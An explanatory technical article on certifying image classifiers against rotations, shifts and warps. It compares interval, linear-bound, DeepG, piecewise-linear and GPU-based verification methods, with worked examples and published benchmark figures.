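# Certified robustness of image classifiers to rotations, shifts and warps: fast verification and the gap to empirical accuracy

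## What do certified and empirical accuracy mean for rotated, shifted and warped images?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. That prediction can change when the content of a picture moves, for example because the camera tilts or the object sits a little off-centre. A spatial transformation is a change in where image content lies. Familiar examples are rotation, scaling, shearing and translation (a plain shift), each specified by one or two numbers, such as an angle, called the transformation parameter, θ. A free-form warp is more general and gives every pixel its own displacement.

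Attacks and certificates both provide evidence about whether a classifier withstands such transformations. An attack searches a range of θ for a value that causes a mistake, and it often finds one on ordinary networks, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). A certificate proves that no value in the range causes a mistake, including the infinitely many values that nobody tried. The two methods give separate accuracy figures, which can differ greatly for the same network.

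### How a transformed image gets its pixel values

A digital image has values only at grid points, while a rotation by seven degrees sends most grid points to places in between. Software therefore works backwards. For each pixel of the output image it computes the position in the original from which that pixel's content came, and reads off a value there. Let (u, v) be the position of an output pixel relative to the centre of the image, with u running to the right and v upwards. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, give the source position, written $T_\theta^{-1}(u,v)$, for the four standard cases:

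- rotation by an angle θ: $(u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta,\; v\cos\theta - u\sin\theta)$
- translation by θ = (a, b): $(u-a,\; v-b)$
- scaling by a factor 1 + θ: $(u/(1+\theta),\; v/(1+\theta))$
- horizontal shearing by θ: $(u-\theta v,\; v)$

The source position (u′, v′) seldom coincides with a grid point, so the software interpolates. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with weights that fall off linearly with horizontal and vertical distance. On a grid with spacing 1 the formula is

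$$I(u',v') = \sum_{(m,n)} x_{m,n}\,(1-|u'-m|)\,(1-|v'-n|),$$

where the sum runs over the four grid points around (u′, v′) and $x_{m,n}$ is the original pixel value at (m, n). The new value of the output pixel is then $I(T_\theta^{-1}(u,v))$. Where the source position falls outside the frame, the verifier of Yang and colleagues fills in black by default.

One pixel is enough to see the arithmetic. Take a 3×3 image that Yang and colleagues use as an example, with rows (0.55, 0.50, 0.42), (0.53, 0.49, 0.51) and (0.56, 0.62, 0.45), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Rotate it by 30 degrees and look at the output pixel just right of the centre, at (1, 0), whose original value is 0.51. Its source position is (cos 30°, −sin 30°), about (0.866, −0.5). The four pixels around that point are the centre (0.49), its right-hand neighbour (0.51), the pixel below the centre (0.62) and the bottom-right corner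 (0.45). The two on the left get a weight of 0.134 × 0.5 = 0.067 each and the two on the right 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433 each. The new value is

0.067 × 0.49 + 0.433 × 0.51 + 0.067 × 0.62 + 0.433 × 0.45 ≈ 0.49.

As θ grows, the source position moves along an arc. Within one grid cell, the pixel value changes smoothly but not linearly, because its formula multiplies sines and cosines of θ. When the arc crosses into the next cell, the value is computed from a different set of four pixels, so the curve of pixel value against θ can have a kink there. Every verifier for these transformations has to handle one such curve for each pixel.

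The definition of a transformed image has stayed stable across the field. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) all map each output pixel back to a position in the original image and interpolate its value there. The 2019 and 2024 papers then adjust brightness and contrast. This last step doesn't move any pixels, but several benchmark ranges include it alongside rotation and scaling.

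### Why a ball of small pixel changes describes a rotation badly

Much of the research on robustness defines a small change differently, as one in which each pixel varies independently by at most some ε. The set of all images within that limit is called an ℓ∞ ball around the original. Yang and colleagues list 4/255 and 8/255 as typical values of ε for CIFAR10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The larger value is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

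Suppose a picture has a sharp vertical edge, with black pixels (0) on one side and white pixels (1) on the other, and we shift it by a fraction s of a pixel towards the black side. By the formula above, each black pixel next to the edge takes the value s. A shift of one thirtieth of a pixel already uses up the allowance of 0.03. A shift of half a pixel, which hardly anybody would notice, changes those pixels by 0.5. Certifying a ball with ε = 0.5 is hopeless, because the ball contains the uniformly grey image whatever picture it is centred on. No classifier can be robust on such balls around both a "3" and an "8", because it would have to give the grey image both labels.

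Rotation adds a complication because displacement grows with distance from the centre. In a 28×28 image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a 5-degree rotation moves content at the corners by about 1.7 pixels and content at the centre hardly at all.

The ball is also the wrong shape. All rotated versions of an MNIST digit lie on a single curve in a 784-dimensional space, whereas the ball extends in all 784 dimensions. Nearly everything in the ball is noise that no rotation produces. A failure inside a large ball is therefore little evidence about rotations, and a proof for a small ball doesn't cover most rotations. Engstrom and colleagues found that training networks to withstand small pixel changes did not make them robust to rotations and shifts. The sensible budget is a range of θ, such as all angles within ±10 degrees, or for warps, a limit on how far pixels may move.

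### Four accuracy figures and their order

A network is truly robust on a labelled test image if it predicts the correct label for every θ in a chosen range that includes "no change". Its true robust accuracy is the share of test images on which it is truly robust. Nobody can measure this by trying every θ, because θ varies continuously. Researchers report three other figures instead.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without any transformation. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every transformation that a given attack tries. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network predicts the correct label under every transformation in the range.

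Empirical accuracy depends on the attack used. With only two or three parameters, the obvious attack is a grid search, which tries evenly spaced values. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) uses 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gives 775 transformed versions of each image, and calls the result grid accuracy. In some of the experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly. This suggests that the coarse grid is adequate, but it proves nothing about the angles in between. Weaker searches overestimate accuracy more. Engstrom and colleagues compared the grid with random sampling and with gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the network's error towards worse values of θ. Gradient ascent is the strongest way to find harmful small pixel changes, but it was unreliable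 for rotations and shifts because the error has many local peaks where the search gets stuck. Empirical accuracy measured with gradient ascent alone may therefore be too high.

For the same network, images and range, the figures always come in this order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The first inequality holds because a valid proof for an image means the network is robust on it. The second holds because no attack can succeed on an image where the network is robust. The third holds because, by definition, an image counts towards empirical accuracy only if the network classifies the untransformed version correctly. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes attacks as over-estimating robustness and verification as under-estimating it. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to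 Bayes Errors* (2024) gives the same relation between certified and empirical accuracy.

Suppose a test set has 100 images and the network classifies 80 of them correctly. For 8 of those 80, an attack finds a rotation that makes the network misclassify the image, which leaves 72. A verifier proves that the network is robust on 60 of the 72 and is inconclusive on the other 12.

| Images | Number | Count as clean | Count as empirically robust | Count as certified |
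|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any rotation | 20 | no | no | no |
| Correct, but the attack finds a failure | 8 | yes | no | no |
| Survive the attack, no proof | 12 | yes | yes | no |
| Proved robust | 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| Accuracy | 100 | 80% | 72% | 60% |

True robust accuracy lies somewhere from 60% to 72%. Empirical robust accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by 12 percentage points, and this gap consists of the 12 undecided images. Each may be a robust image that the verifier was too crude to prove, or a fragile one that the network misclassifies at an angle the attack missed. If a finer search broke 3 of them and a better verifier proved 7 more robust, certified accuracy would rise to 67% and empirical accuracy would fall to 69%, with no change to the network.

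Papers use different denominators for certified percentages, so subtracting one published figure from another can mislead. The 60 certified images above are 60% of the test set but 75% of the images the network classified correctly. Batten and colleagues report 92.9% for rotations within ±30 degrees on an MNIST network, counting only correctly classified images. Cohen and colleagues, comparing their own tool on the first 100 test images, convert that figure to 91 out of 100 because the network misclassified two.

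Certified accuracy also depends on which test images are used. Yang and colleagues certified 42.3% of the full 10,000-image CIFAR10 test set for one small convolutional network, under scaling by up to 1% and rotation by up to 1 degree with slight changes in contrast and brightness. With the same network and verifier, they certified 49% of the 100 images used in earlier work. Even a random sample of 100 has a standard error of about 5 points when the certified rate is near 50%, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between papers may be due to chance.

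### What a certificate guarantees

The order of the figures depends on the verifier being sound, which means that it never declares an image robust when it is not. A program can easily be sound by always returning "not proved", but its certified accuracy is then zero. Testing 775 transformed copies of an image and then declaring it robust is not sound, because the classifier may fail on a transformation between two grid points.

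Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case, so if it does not certify an input, a real counterexample exists. An incomplete verifier may leave some cases undecided. In their survey, Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (a ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0), and that all the complete methods they cover need exponential time in the worst case. Proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The survey cites two research groups who found that rounding errors made some complete verifiers unsound, and that an adversary could exploit this to fool them.

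All of this concerns deterministic certificates, which hold without exception. A probabilistic certificate comes from a random procedure that may wrongly certify a fragile image with some small probability, say 0.1%. Most such certificates come from randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over random perturbations. Yang and colleagues call these methods unsound, while Li and colleagues put them in a separate category. An error rate of 0.1% per image allows up to ten false certificates, on average, in a test set of 10,000, so certified accuracy based on probabilistic certificates is a lower bound only with a stated confidence.

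### Three ways to push a set of images through a network

A verifier starts from a relaxation, a simpler and larger set that contains every transformed image, and works out what scores the network could produce anywhere in that set. The margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's. If the smallest possible margin is positive for every rival, the prediction cannot change. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on it. If that bound is positive for every rival, it proves the prediction cannot change, but a negative bound leaves the case undecided, as Batten and colleagues point out.

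Interval propagation is the simplest method. It gives every pixel a constant minimum and maximum and carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the minimum of each input with a positive weight and the maximum of each input with a negative weight; the upper bound does the reverse. A ReLU acts on both ends of the interval. The method takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. However, an interval doesn't record where a number came from. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

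Linear bound propagation fixes this by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions of earlier quantities. It writes the difference as x − x, cancels the terms, and gets exactly 0. DeepPoly and CROWN, two verifiers from the late 2010s, work this way, and Cohen and colleagues still used CROWN in 2026.

Subtracting the class scores before bounding them can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a toy network whose two input pixels range over [0, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.75] under a slight warp. Call its two hidden neurons, after their ReLUs, h and k. The correct class scores k − h and the rival scores −2h. Intervals put the correct score between −0.375 and 0.875 and the rival's between −1 and 0. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. But h occurs in both scores, and subtracting the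 expressions first gives a margin of k + h. Since h is never negative and k is at least 0.125, the margin is at least 0.125 and the network is robust to the warp.

Linear bounds lose precision too, at any ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive. If that input, z, ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the true output is a bent line, and the best single straight line above it is

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

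With l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, this bound is 0.5z + 0.25. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the bound allows anything up to 0.25. This looseness doesn't arise when a ReLU's input keeps the same sign over the whole set. Looser bounds in one layer mean that more ReLUs in the next have inputs that could take either sign, so small errors grow in deep networks.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) removes the slack. For each ambiguous ReLU it adds a variable a that may only be 0 or 1, and describes the output r by four inequalities:

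$$r \ge 0,\quad r \ge z,\quad r \le u\,a,\quad r \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. A solver can then find the true minimum margin over any input set defined by linear inequalities. But with n ambiguous ReLUs, the solver may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones. Li and colleagues reported that networks without special training were hard to verify this way even on MNIST, and in 2026 Cohen and colleagues still described MILP as difficult to scale to large networks.

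For spatial transformations, an exact MILP verifier can still fail to decide whether a classifier is robust. It checks a relaxation of the set of transformed images, which also contains images that no rotation can produce. If the solver finds a misclassified image, it may be one of these, and running the solver longer won't determine whether any actual rotation is misclassified.

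## How can every rotated or scaled version of an image be enclosed?

A verifier encloses the transformed images in a larger set, called a relaxation, and the choice of relaxation strongly affects how much the verifier can prove. On one MNIST network, replacing constant pixel bounds with sloping ones raised the share of images that the same verifier certified from 7% to 88%.

### The true set is not convex

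A row of three pixels with values 0, 1, 0 can be shifted by θ pixels, from one pixel left (θ = −1) to one pixel right (θ = 1). Interpolation turns the row into (−θ, 1 + θ, 0) for shifts to the left and (0, 1 − θ, θ) for shifts to the right. The shifted rows form a path from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) with a sharp corner at (0, 1, 0). The midpoint of the two ends is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which no shift produces. The set of shifted rows is therefore not convex, because a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its members. Under rotation, the path also bends between its corners.

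A list of linear inequalities always describes a convex set, so even the tightest such enclosure contains averages such as the grey pair. This limits what a verifier can prove in a single pass through the network. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a verifier that uses linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every average of them. The paper shows two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. If a classifier labels all three images correctly, no such verifier can certify both 3s in the same pass, because it would also certify the 8 as a 3.

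Parameter splitting addresses this by cutting the range of θ into small cells and certifying each cell separately. Within a cell the path is shorter and straighter, so a convex set fits it more tightly. If every cell is certified, the network is robust over the whole range. Each cell requires one pass through the network, and the number of cells needed depends on how tightly the convex set encloses the path in each.

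### Bounding one operation at a time

The most direct way to build an enclosure is to propagate the range of θ through the transformation one arithmetic operation at a time, just as interval propagation carries pixel ranges through a network. The DeepPoly verifier handled rotations this way in 2019. Each operation makes the enclosure somewhat looser.

Suppose the pixel's value is

$$g(\theta) = \theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 \quad\text{for } 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

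As θ goes from 0 to 1, θ − θ²/2 rises from 0 to 0.5, flattening towards the end. Interval arithmetic bounds θ by [0, 1] and θ²/2 by [0, 0.5], so it bounds their difference by [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide as the true range. The value −0.5 would need θ = 0 in the first term and θ = 1 in the second. Splitting the interval into smaller cells tightens the bounds. For the cell [0, 0.5], the same arithmetic gives [−0.125, 0.5], against a true range of [0, 0.375]. Computing a real pixel takes a much longer chain of operations, with sines, cosines, absolute values and products of weights.

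Even perfect endpoints would leave a second problem, because the interval [0, 0.5] doesn't depend on θ. It allows this pixel to be 0.5 at θ = 0, where the value is really 0, and it allows different pixels to take values from different angles at once. But as Yang and colleagues point out, constant bounds also take very little computation to propagate because they don't depend on θ, so a verifier that uses them can handle far more cells.

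Mohapatra and colleagues replaced the constants with linear functions but still bounded one operation at a time. Their tool, Semantify-NN, writes the transformation as an extra layer in front of the network. For a given picture, the combined network has θ as its only input, and existing verifiers can process it like any other network. Rotation makes this extra layer hard to bound. An original pixel's weight in a given output pixel is zero at most angles, but rises to as much as 1 and falls back within a very small range of angles. Any straight line that stays above this spike is much too high at nearly all other angles. The bounds were very loose even over a range of 2 degrees, and Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that good results on MNIST and CIFAR10 would require about 40,000 cells.

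To avoid 40,000 passes they introduced implicit splitting. The verifier computes each neuron's range separately for every small cell, merges those ranges, and builds a single set of linear bounds on the merged range, so one pass serves many cells. For a fully connected MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer and the label 2 × 1024, the average angle they could certify was 0.6 degrees without splitting and 2.5 degrees with 10 implicit cells. When they also cut the range into ordinary cells of 0.5 degrees, with 100 implicit cells inside each, it reached 46 degrees. For a small convolutional CIFAR10 network the same three settings gave 0.008, 0.04 and 10.7 degrees. (These are average angles over 200 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the rival for each, so they don't translate into certified accuracy.)

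Implicit cells could not replace ordinary ones. In a test on 10 MNIST images, adding 15 implicit cells to each 3-degree ordinary cell still gave an average certified angle below 1 degree. Mohapatra and colleagues suspect that the averaging problem is the cause, since a single pass must also certify all blends of the rotated images.

### DeepG fits two lines to each pixel

DeepG, a system by Balunović and colleagues, treats the inverse transformation, the interpolation and any change in a pixel's contrast and brightness as one function g(θ), instead of bounding each operation separately. It looks for one straight line below the function's graph and one above, aiming for the valid pair that encloses the smallest area. With two or more parameters, the lines become planes and the area becomes a volume, but the procedure is the same. It has three steps, described here for the lower line.

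First, DeepG picks P values of θ from the cell, computes the pixel at each, and fits a line aθ + b that lies as close as possible below those points:

$$\min_{a,b}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(g(\theta_p) - a\theta_p - b\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad a\theta_p + b \le g(\theta_p)\ \text{for every } p.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The resulting line does not exceed the curve at the sampled values, but the curve may dip below the line between them.

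DeepG then limits how far it can dip. Call the distance from the line up to the curve the residual, r(θ) = g(θ) − aθ − b. A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how fast a function can change. If DeepG knows one for r, then a single evaluation at the midpoint m of an interval of width w says something about the whole interval:

$$r(\theta) \ge r(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}Lw.$$

DeepG finds L by automatically differentiating the pixel function and running interval arithmetic on the derivative. The intervals are as loose here as elsewhere, but the looseness matters less because an L that is too large adds work to the final step and leaves the enclosure almost as tight.

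Finally, DeepG lowers the line far enough to cover the worst dip that L still allows. To keep this shift small, it uses branch and bound. It splits the range of θ into pieces, computes a guaranteed minimum on each, and keeps splitting the piece with the lowest guaranteed minimum. It stops when that minimum is within a chosen tolerance ε of the lowest value it has actually found. DeepG uses these pieces only to compute the shift, so the network verifier still gets one pair of lines for the whole cell.

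All three steps are easy to follow on the made-up pixel. Sampled at 0, 0.5 and 1, g takes the values 0, 0.375 and 0.5. The best line below these points is 0.5θ, which touches the first and the last. The residual is

$$r(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta(1-\theta),$$

its slope is 0.5 − θ, and so L = 0.5. With a single piece covering [0, 1], the midpoint residual is 0.125 and the guarantee is 0.125 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. DeepG would have to lower the line to 0.5θ − 0.125. With five pieces of width 0.2, the worst guarantee comes from the two outermost, whose midpoints are 0.1 and 0.9. There the residual is 0.045 and the guarantee is 0.045 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.005. The correction has shrunk by a factor of 25.

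This line needed no correction, since r is never negative, but DeepG shifts it because a few evaluations cannot rule out negative values. Branch and bound subdivides only the intervals where doubt remains. After two rounds of halving, r is guaranteed to be at least 0.055 on the two middle quarters of [0, 1], so only the outer quarters need further cuts. DeepG also checks whether the slope of r can change sign on an interval. If it cannot, the minimum must be at an endpoint. On [0, 0.2] the slope is always positive, so the minimum is at the left end, where r is exactly 0. This removes the correction for the made-up pixel, apart from the tolerance.

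The correction can be essential for the upper bound. Several lines fit the three samples equally well from above, including 0.25θ + 0.25. At θ = 0.75 this line is at 0.4375, below the curve's value of 0.469. A verifier that used this line without the correction would leave out pixel values that occur, and its certificates would be unsound. With more samples, the linear program gives 0.5θ + 0.125, which touches the curve at θ = 0.5 and stays above it everywhere else.

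Balunović and colleagues give the example of one pixel in an MNIST digit rotated by 0 to 45 degrees. From five sampled angles, they obtain the line 1.07 − 0.90θ, with θ in radians, as a first lower bound on the pixel's brightness. This line is too high near θ = 0, where it exceeds the maximum brightness of 1. The Lipschitz search bounds the violation at 0.08, and with a tolerance of 0.02 the final line is 0.97 − 0.90θ.

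Although DeepG samples at random, its certificates are deterministic. Unlucky samples give a poorly fitting line, which the correction makes valid by loosening the enclosure. Balunović and colleagues also prove that with enough samples the enclosed volume comes arbitrarily close to the smallest possible, up to the tolerance. In practice, few samples are enough. For rotations within ±2 degrees combined with scaling within ±5%, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 certified 96.5% of images, while 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 certified 98.2%. A coarse tolerance lowered the rate much more, to 54.8% with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1.

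### DeepG against intervals

To measure the gain, Balunović and colleagues passed both kinds of enclosure to the same network verifier, DeepPoly, with the same cells, and gave the interval method roughly the same computing time. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset and discarded the misclassified ones, so the percentages below refer to correctly classified images. The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, are convolutional with three layers and 9,618 neurons. The CIFAR10 networks have four layers and 45,216 neurons. Each row has its own network, trained on images with that row's transformation and on adversarial pixel noise.

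| Dataset and range | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±3%, rotation ±3°, shearing ±2% | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
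| CIFAR10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

Intervals work to some extent when θ is a single number, but hardly at all when it has two or more parameters. Extra parameters also weaken DeepG, but much less. When Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG on the first 100 test images for their 2026 comparison, it certified 86 of the 98 correctly classified MNIST images for rotations within ±30° and 65 of the 74 correctly classified CIFAR10 images for rotations within ±10°. Both are 87.8% of the correctly classified images, but certified accuracy, which counts all 100 images, is 86% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR10.

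Unlike the interval method, DeepG uses bounds that are linear in θ and derives them for the whole chain of operations at once. To separate the effects of these two changes, Balunović and colleagues built an intermediate method that computes linear bounds operation by operation. For translations of up to 0.25 pixels, intervals certified 0% of images, the intermediate method 14% and DeepG 90%. For scaling by up to 4% the rates were 0%, 23% and 75%, and for shearing by up to 10% they were 0%, 12% and 38%. Linear bounds alone bring a modest gain, and most of the improvement comes from treating the transformation as a single function. This is good evidence that the slack added at each operation was the main problem.

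DeepG's bounds also certified more images than interval bounds on two much larger CIFAR10 networks under rotations within ±2 degrees. On ResNet-Tiny, with 312,000 neurons and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, DeepG's bounds certified 91.1% of images and interval bounds 1.3%. On ResNet-18, with 558,000 neurons, the rates were 82.2% and 77.8%. ResNet-18 had been trained in a way that makes interval proofs succeed, so the looser interval bounds could still certify most images, but its clean accuracy was only 40.2%.

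### Several lines instead of one

A straight line fits a bent curve badly, and over a wide range of θ most pixel curves bend. Batten and colleagues responded with the piecewise linear method, PWL, which uses several lines on each side:

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,q}\{a_j\theta + b_j\} \;\le\; g(\theta) \;\le\; \min_{j=1,\dots,q}\{c_j\theta + d_j\}.$$

At each θ, the lower bound is the highest of q lines and the upper bound is the lowest of another q lines. The enclosure is still convex, because it consists of the points above every lower line and below every upper line. Each extra line adds one linear inequality and no binary variables.

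For the made-up pixel, PWL with q = 2 keeps the lower line 0.5θ and splits the upper bound at θ = 0.5. From the same three samples, it fits 0.75θ on the left half and 0.25θ + 0.25 on the right. The curve rises above each of these lines by at most 0.031, so PWL shifts both up by that amount, and they just touch the curve. The area between the lower and upper bounds is 0.5 for the best constant bounds, 0.125 for the best single lines and 0.094 with two upper lines. More upper lines would bring it closer to 0.083, the area between the curve and its chord, which is the minimum for any convex enclosure. A second lower line would not help, since 0.5θ is already the highest convex function that fits under this curve.

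The benefit therefore depends on the shape of the curve. Batten and colleagues found that PWL works best on pixel curves with a single sharp bend. On curves with many ups and downs, the two lines have to stay so flat that they nearly coincide. For MNIST rotations, the relative reduction in area kept growing up to 15 degrees, but for scaling it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined.

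Fitting all q lines together is difficult because the best lines and the points where one takes over from another depend on each other. PWL therefore fixes the split in advance, at the sampled θ where the curve lies farthest from the opposite single-line bound. It then solves one linear program for each side, requiring every line to bound all the samples, including those on the other side. Each line is shifted as in DeepG, with its own Lipschitz search. Batten and colleagues prove that some choice of split would give the best possible fit to the samples, but their rule for choosing it is a heuristic. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes the PWL bounds as optimal for a given number of splits, but the proof does not establish this for splits chosen by the heuristic.

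Durand and colleagues reimplemented PWL to extend it to camera motion, and made several repairs. Their version splits both bounds instead of only one, which made the enclosures up to 7% smaller at 20 degrees and about 1% smaller at 5 degrees in a comparison on plain rotations. They also added values of θ that the earlier code had skipped in its search for the steepest slope. Skipping them could in principle make the method unsound, since an L that is too small gives a shift that is too small. They describe the change as making the method more exact and do not claim to have found a false certificate.

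PWL also needs a suitable network verifier. DeepPoly and CROWN accept only one linear function on each side, so they would have to pick one of PWL's two lines and drop the other. A MILP solver accepts all the inequalities, which is why Batten and colleagues used VENUS, a MILP-based verifier that is complete for the enclosure it receives. Durand and colleagues also used VENUS, but changed it to compute neuron ranges from the sloping constraints instead of from fixed intervals, which tightened its treatment of the ReLUs.

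### PWL against DeepG

Batten and colleagues first compared single lines with pairs of lines on 50 random MNIST test images, using VENUS for both. They did not split the parameter range, so one enclosure had to cover all of it, and they allowed 30 minutes per image. The table shows the share of the 50 images certified for a network with two convolutional layers.

| Transformation and limit | Single lines | PWL |
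|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling, 1.3× | 0% | 10% |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

Certified shares rose by 32 percentage points for both shearing and translation, which appears to be the source of the headline claim that PWL resolves "up to 32%" more cases. The figure is thus a share of all 50 images, equal to 16 images, on the most favourable network. In relative terms, a rise from 18% to 50% would be nearly a tripling. On a fully connected network with two layers of 256 units, the gain was 0 to 6 points, at ranges so small that most pixel curves were nearly straight. With six such layers, neither method certified more than 2% of images for any transformation.

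The two-layer results also suggest that some reported counterexamples are images that no transformation can produce. For shearing by 0.2, VENUS certified 20% of the images with single lines and 26% with PWL, and reported counterexamples for the rest in each case. If both verifications are sound, three of the images with a counterexample under single lines were robust, so no shear can produce those counterexamples.

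A second comparison, with DeepG's published results, used parameter splitting and measured the percentage of correctly classified images that were certified. On the MNIST network with rotation ±30°, DeepG certified 87.8%, single lines with VENUS 90.8% and PWL 92.9%. On CIFAR10, with rotation ±2° and shearing ±2%, DeepG certified 54.2%, single lines with VENUS 65.0% and PWL 66.0%. Nearly all of the 12-point gain on CIFAR10 came from replacing DeepPoly with VENUS and adding the constraint that pixels stay within their legal range. The extra lines added one point on CIFAR10 and two images out of 98 on MNIST. Batten and colleagues attribute this small difference to the splitting, which leaves little curvature in each cell for a second line to capture.

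It is also unclear whether the PWL run on MNIST covered all of DeepG's range, and if it covered only half, the two percentages are not comparable. Batten and colleagues describe their test as ten sub-problems of 3 degrees, or 30 degrees in total, while Cohen and colleagues list it as cells of 6 degrees over the full 60 degrees from −30° to 30°.

Using smaller cells mattered more than using more lines. In the 2026 tests by Cohen and colleagues, DeepG with its single lines certified 86 of the 98 correctly classified MNIST images with 6-degree cells and all 98 with 1-degree cells, though the smaller cells took more than four times as long per image.

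## How was geometric certification made fast?

Small cells make enclosures tight, but the verifier needs a separate enclosure for every cell of every image. Early methods took so long to compute each enclosure that they could use only a few. Between 2021 and 2026, three groups reduced the computing time in different ways. Yang and colleagues used looser enclosures that a graphics processor (GPU) can produce in huge numbers. Cohen and colleagues reworked DeepG so that a GPU can compute its tight lines. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) replaced DeepG's search with a formula that works for three-dimensional shapes.

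### Where the time went

To certify a cell, the verifier first encloses the transformed images and then propagates the enclosure through the network. Yang and colleagues reported on a conference poster that the first step took 22.81 seconds for CIFAR10 and the second took 0.004 seconds. For Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, the steps took 62.83 and 0.018 seconds.

These figures are for a batch of 128 images. The first step used the interval algorithm from Semantify-NN, which runs sequentially on a CPU. The second step used interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, probably on the machine's GPU. The ratio of more than 5,000 is therefore specific to this pairing. For DeepG, by contrast, Balunović and colleagues reported in 2019 that computing the lines took only a small part of the total time. DeepG passes its lines to DeepPoly, and propagating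 linear bounds takes far more computation than propagating constants.

The imbalance mattered most to Yang and colleagues because they wanted to certify images during training, when every batch needs new enclosures. At 22.81 seconds per batch, computing the enclosures alone would take about two and a half hours for a single pass through CIFAR10's 50,000 training images.

### The Fast Geometric Verifier

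The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which Yang and colleagues published in 2022, gives each pixel a constant minimum and maximum, as earlier interval methods did. FGV is fast because it computes the interpolation weights once for each cell of θ and reuses them for every image in the batch. It can do this because the source positions and weights depend only on the transformation and the image size, and the pixel values enter the interpolation formula last.

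FGV first applies interval arithmetic to the inverse transformation, which gives a range of possible source positions for each output pixel. To find the weights of the original pixels near those positions, it computes the weight of every original pixel for every output pixel. For a 32×32 image that is about a million weights, typically more than 99% of them zero. A sequential program looks up only the nearby pixels, but their number and location differ from one output pixel to the next, which makes the lookup hard to parallelise on a GPU.

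FGV then discards the zeros. It lists the remaining weights, each with the row and column of the original pixel it multiplies, and records how many weights belong to each output pixel. To process an image, it looks up the listed pixels, multiplies them by their weights and sums the products for each output pixel. The list is the same for all images and colour channels, so the GPU can process them together.

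The 3×3 image from the rotation example also shows how the bounds come out. Scale it by up to 2% in either direction and look again at the pixel just right of the centre, whose value is 0.51. Its horizontal source position is 1 divided by a number between 0.98 and 1.02, so it lies in [0.98, 1.02]. The weight of the pixel itself then lies in [0.98, 1], and the weight of the centre pixel, whose value is 0.49, in [0, 0.02]. FGV adds the two products:

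$$[0.98,\,1]\times 0.51 + [0,\,0.02]\times 0.49 \approx [0.50,\,0.52].$$

The true maximum is 0.51. FGV computes 0.52 because it lets both weights reach their maximum at once, although the actual weights never add up to more than 1.

Smaller cells reduce this slack, and FGV is fast enough to use many of them. For CIFAR10 rotations within ±10 degrees, it used 100,000 cells per image, each 0.0002 degrees wide. With cells that small, the widest pixel interval in an image averages about 0.00017, far less than the 0.004 between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. For MNIST rotations within ±30 degrees, 240 cells of 0.25 degrees were enough on a network trained for FGV.

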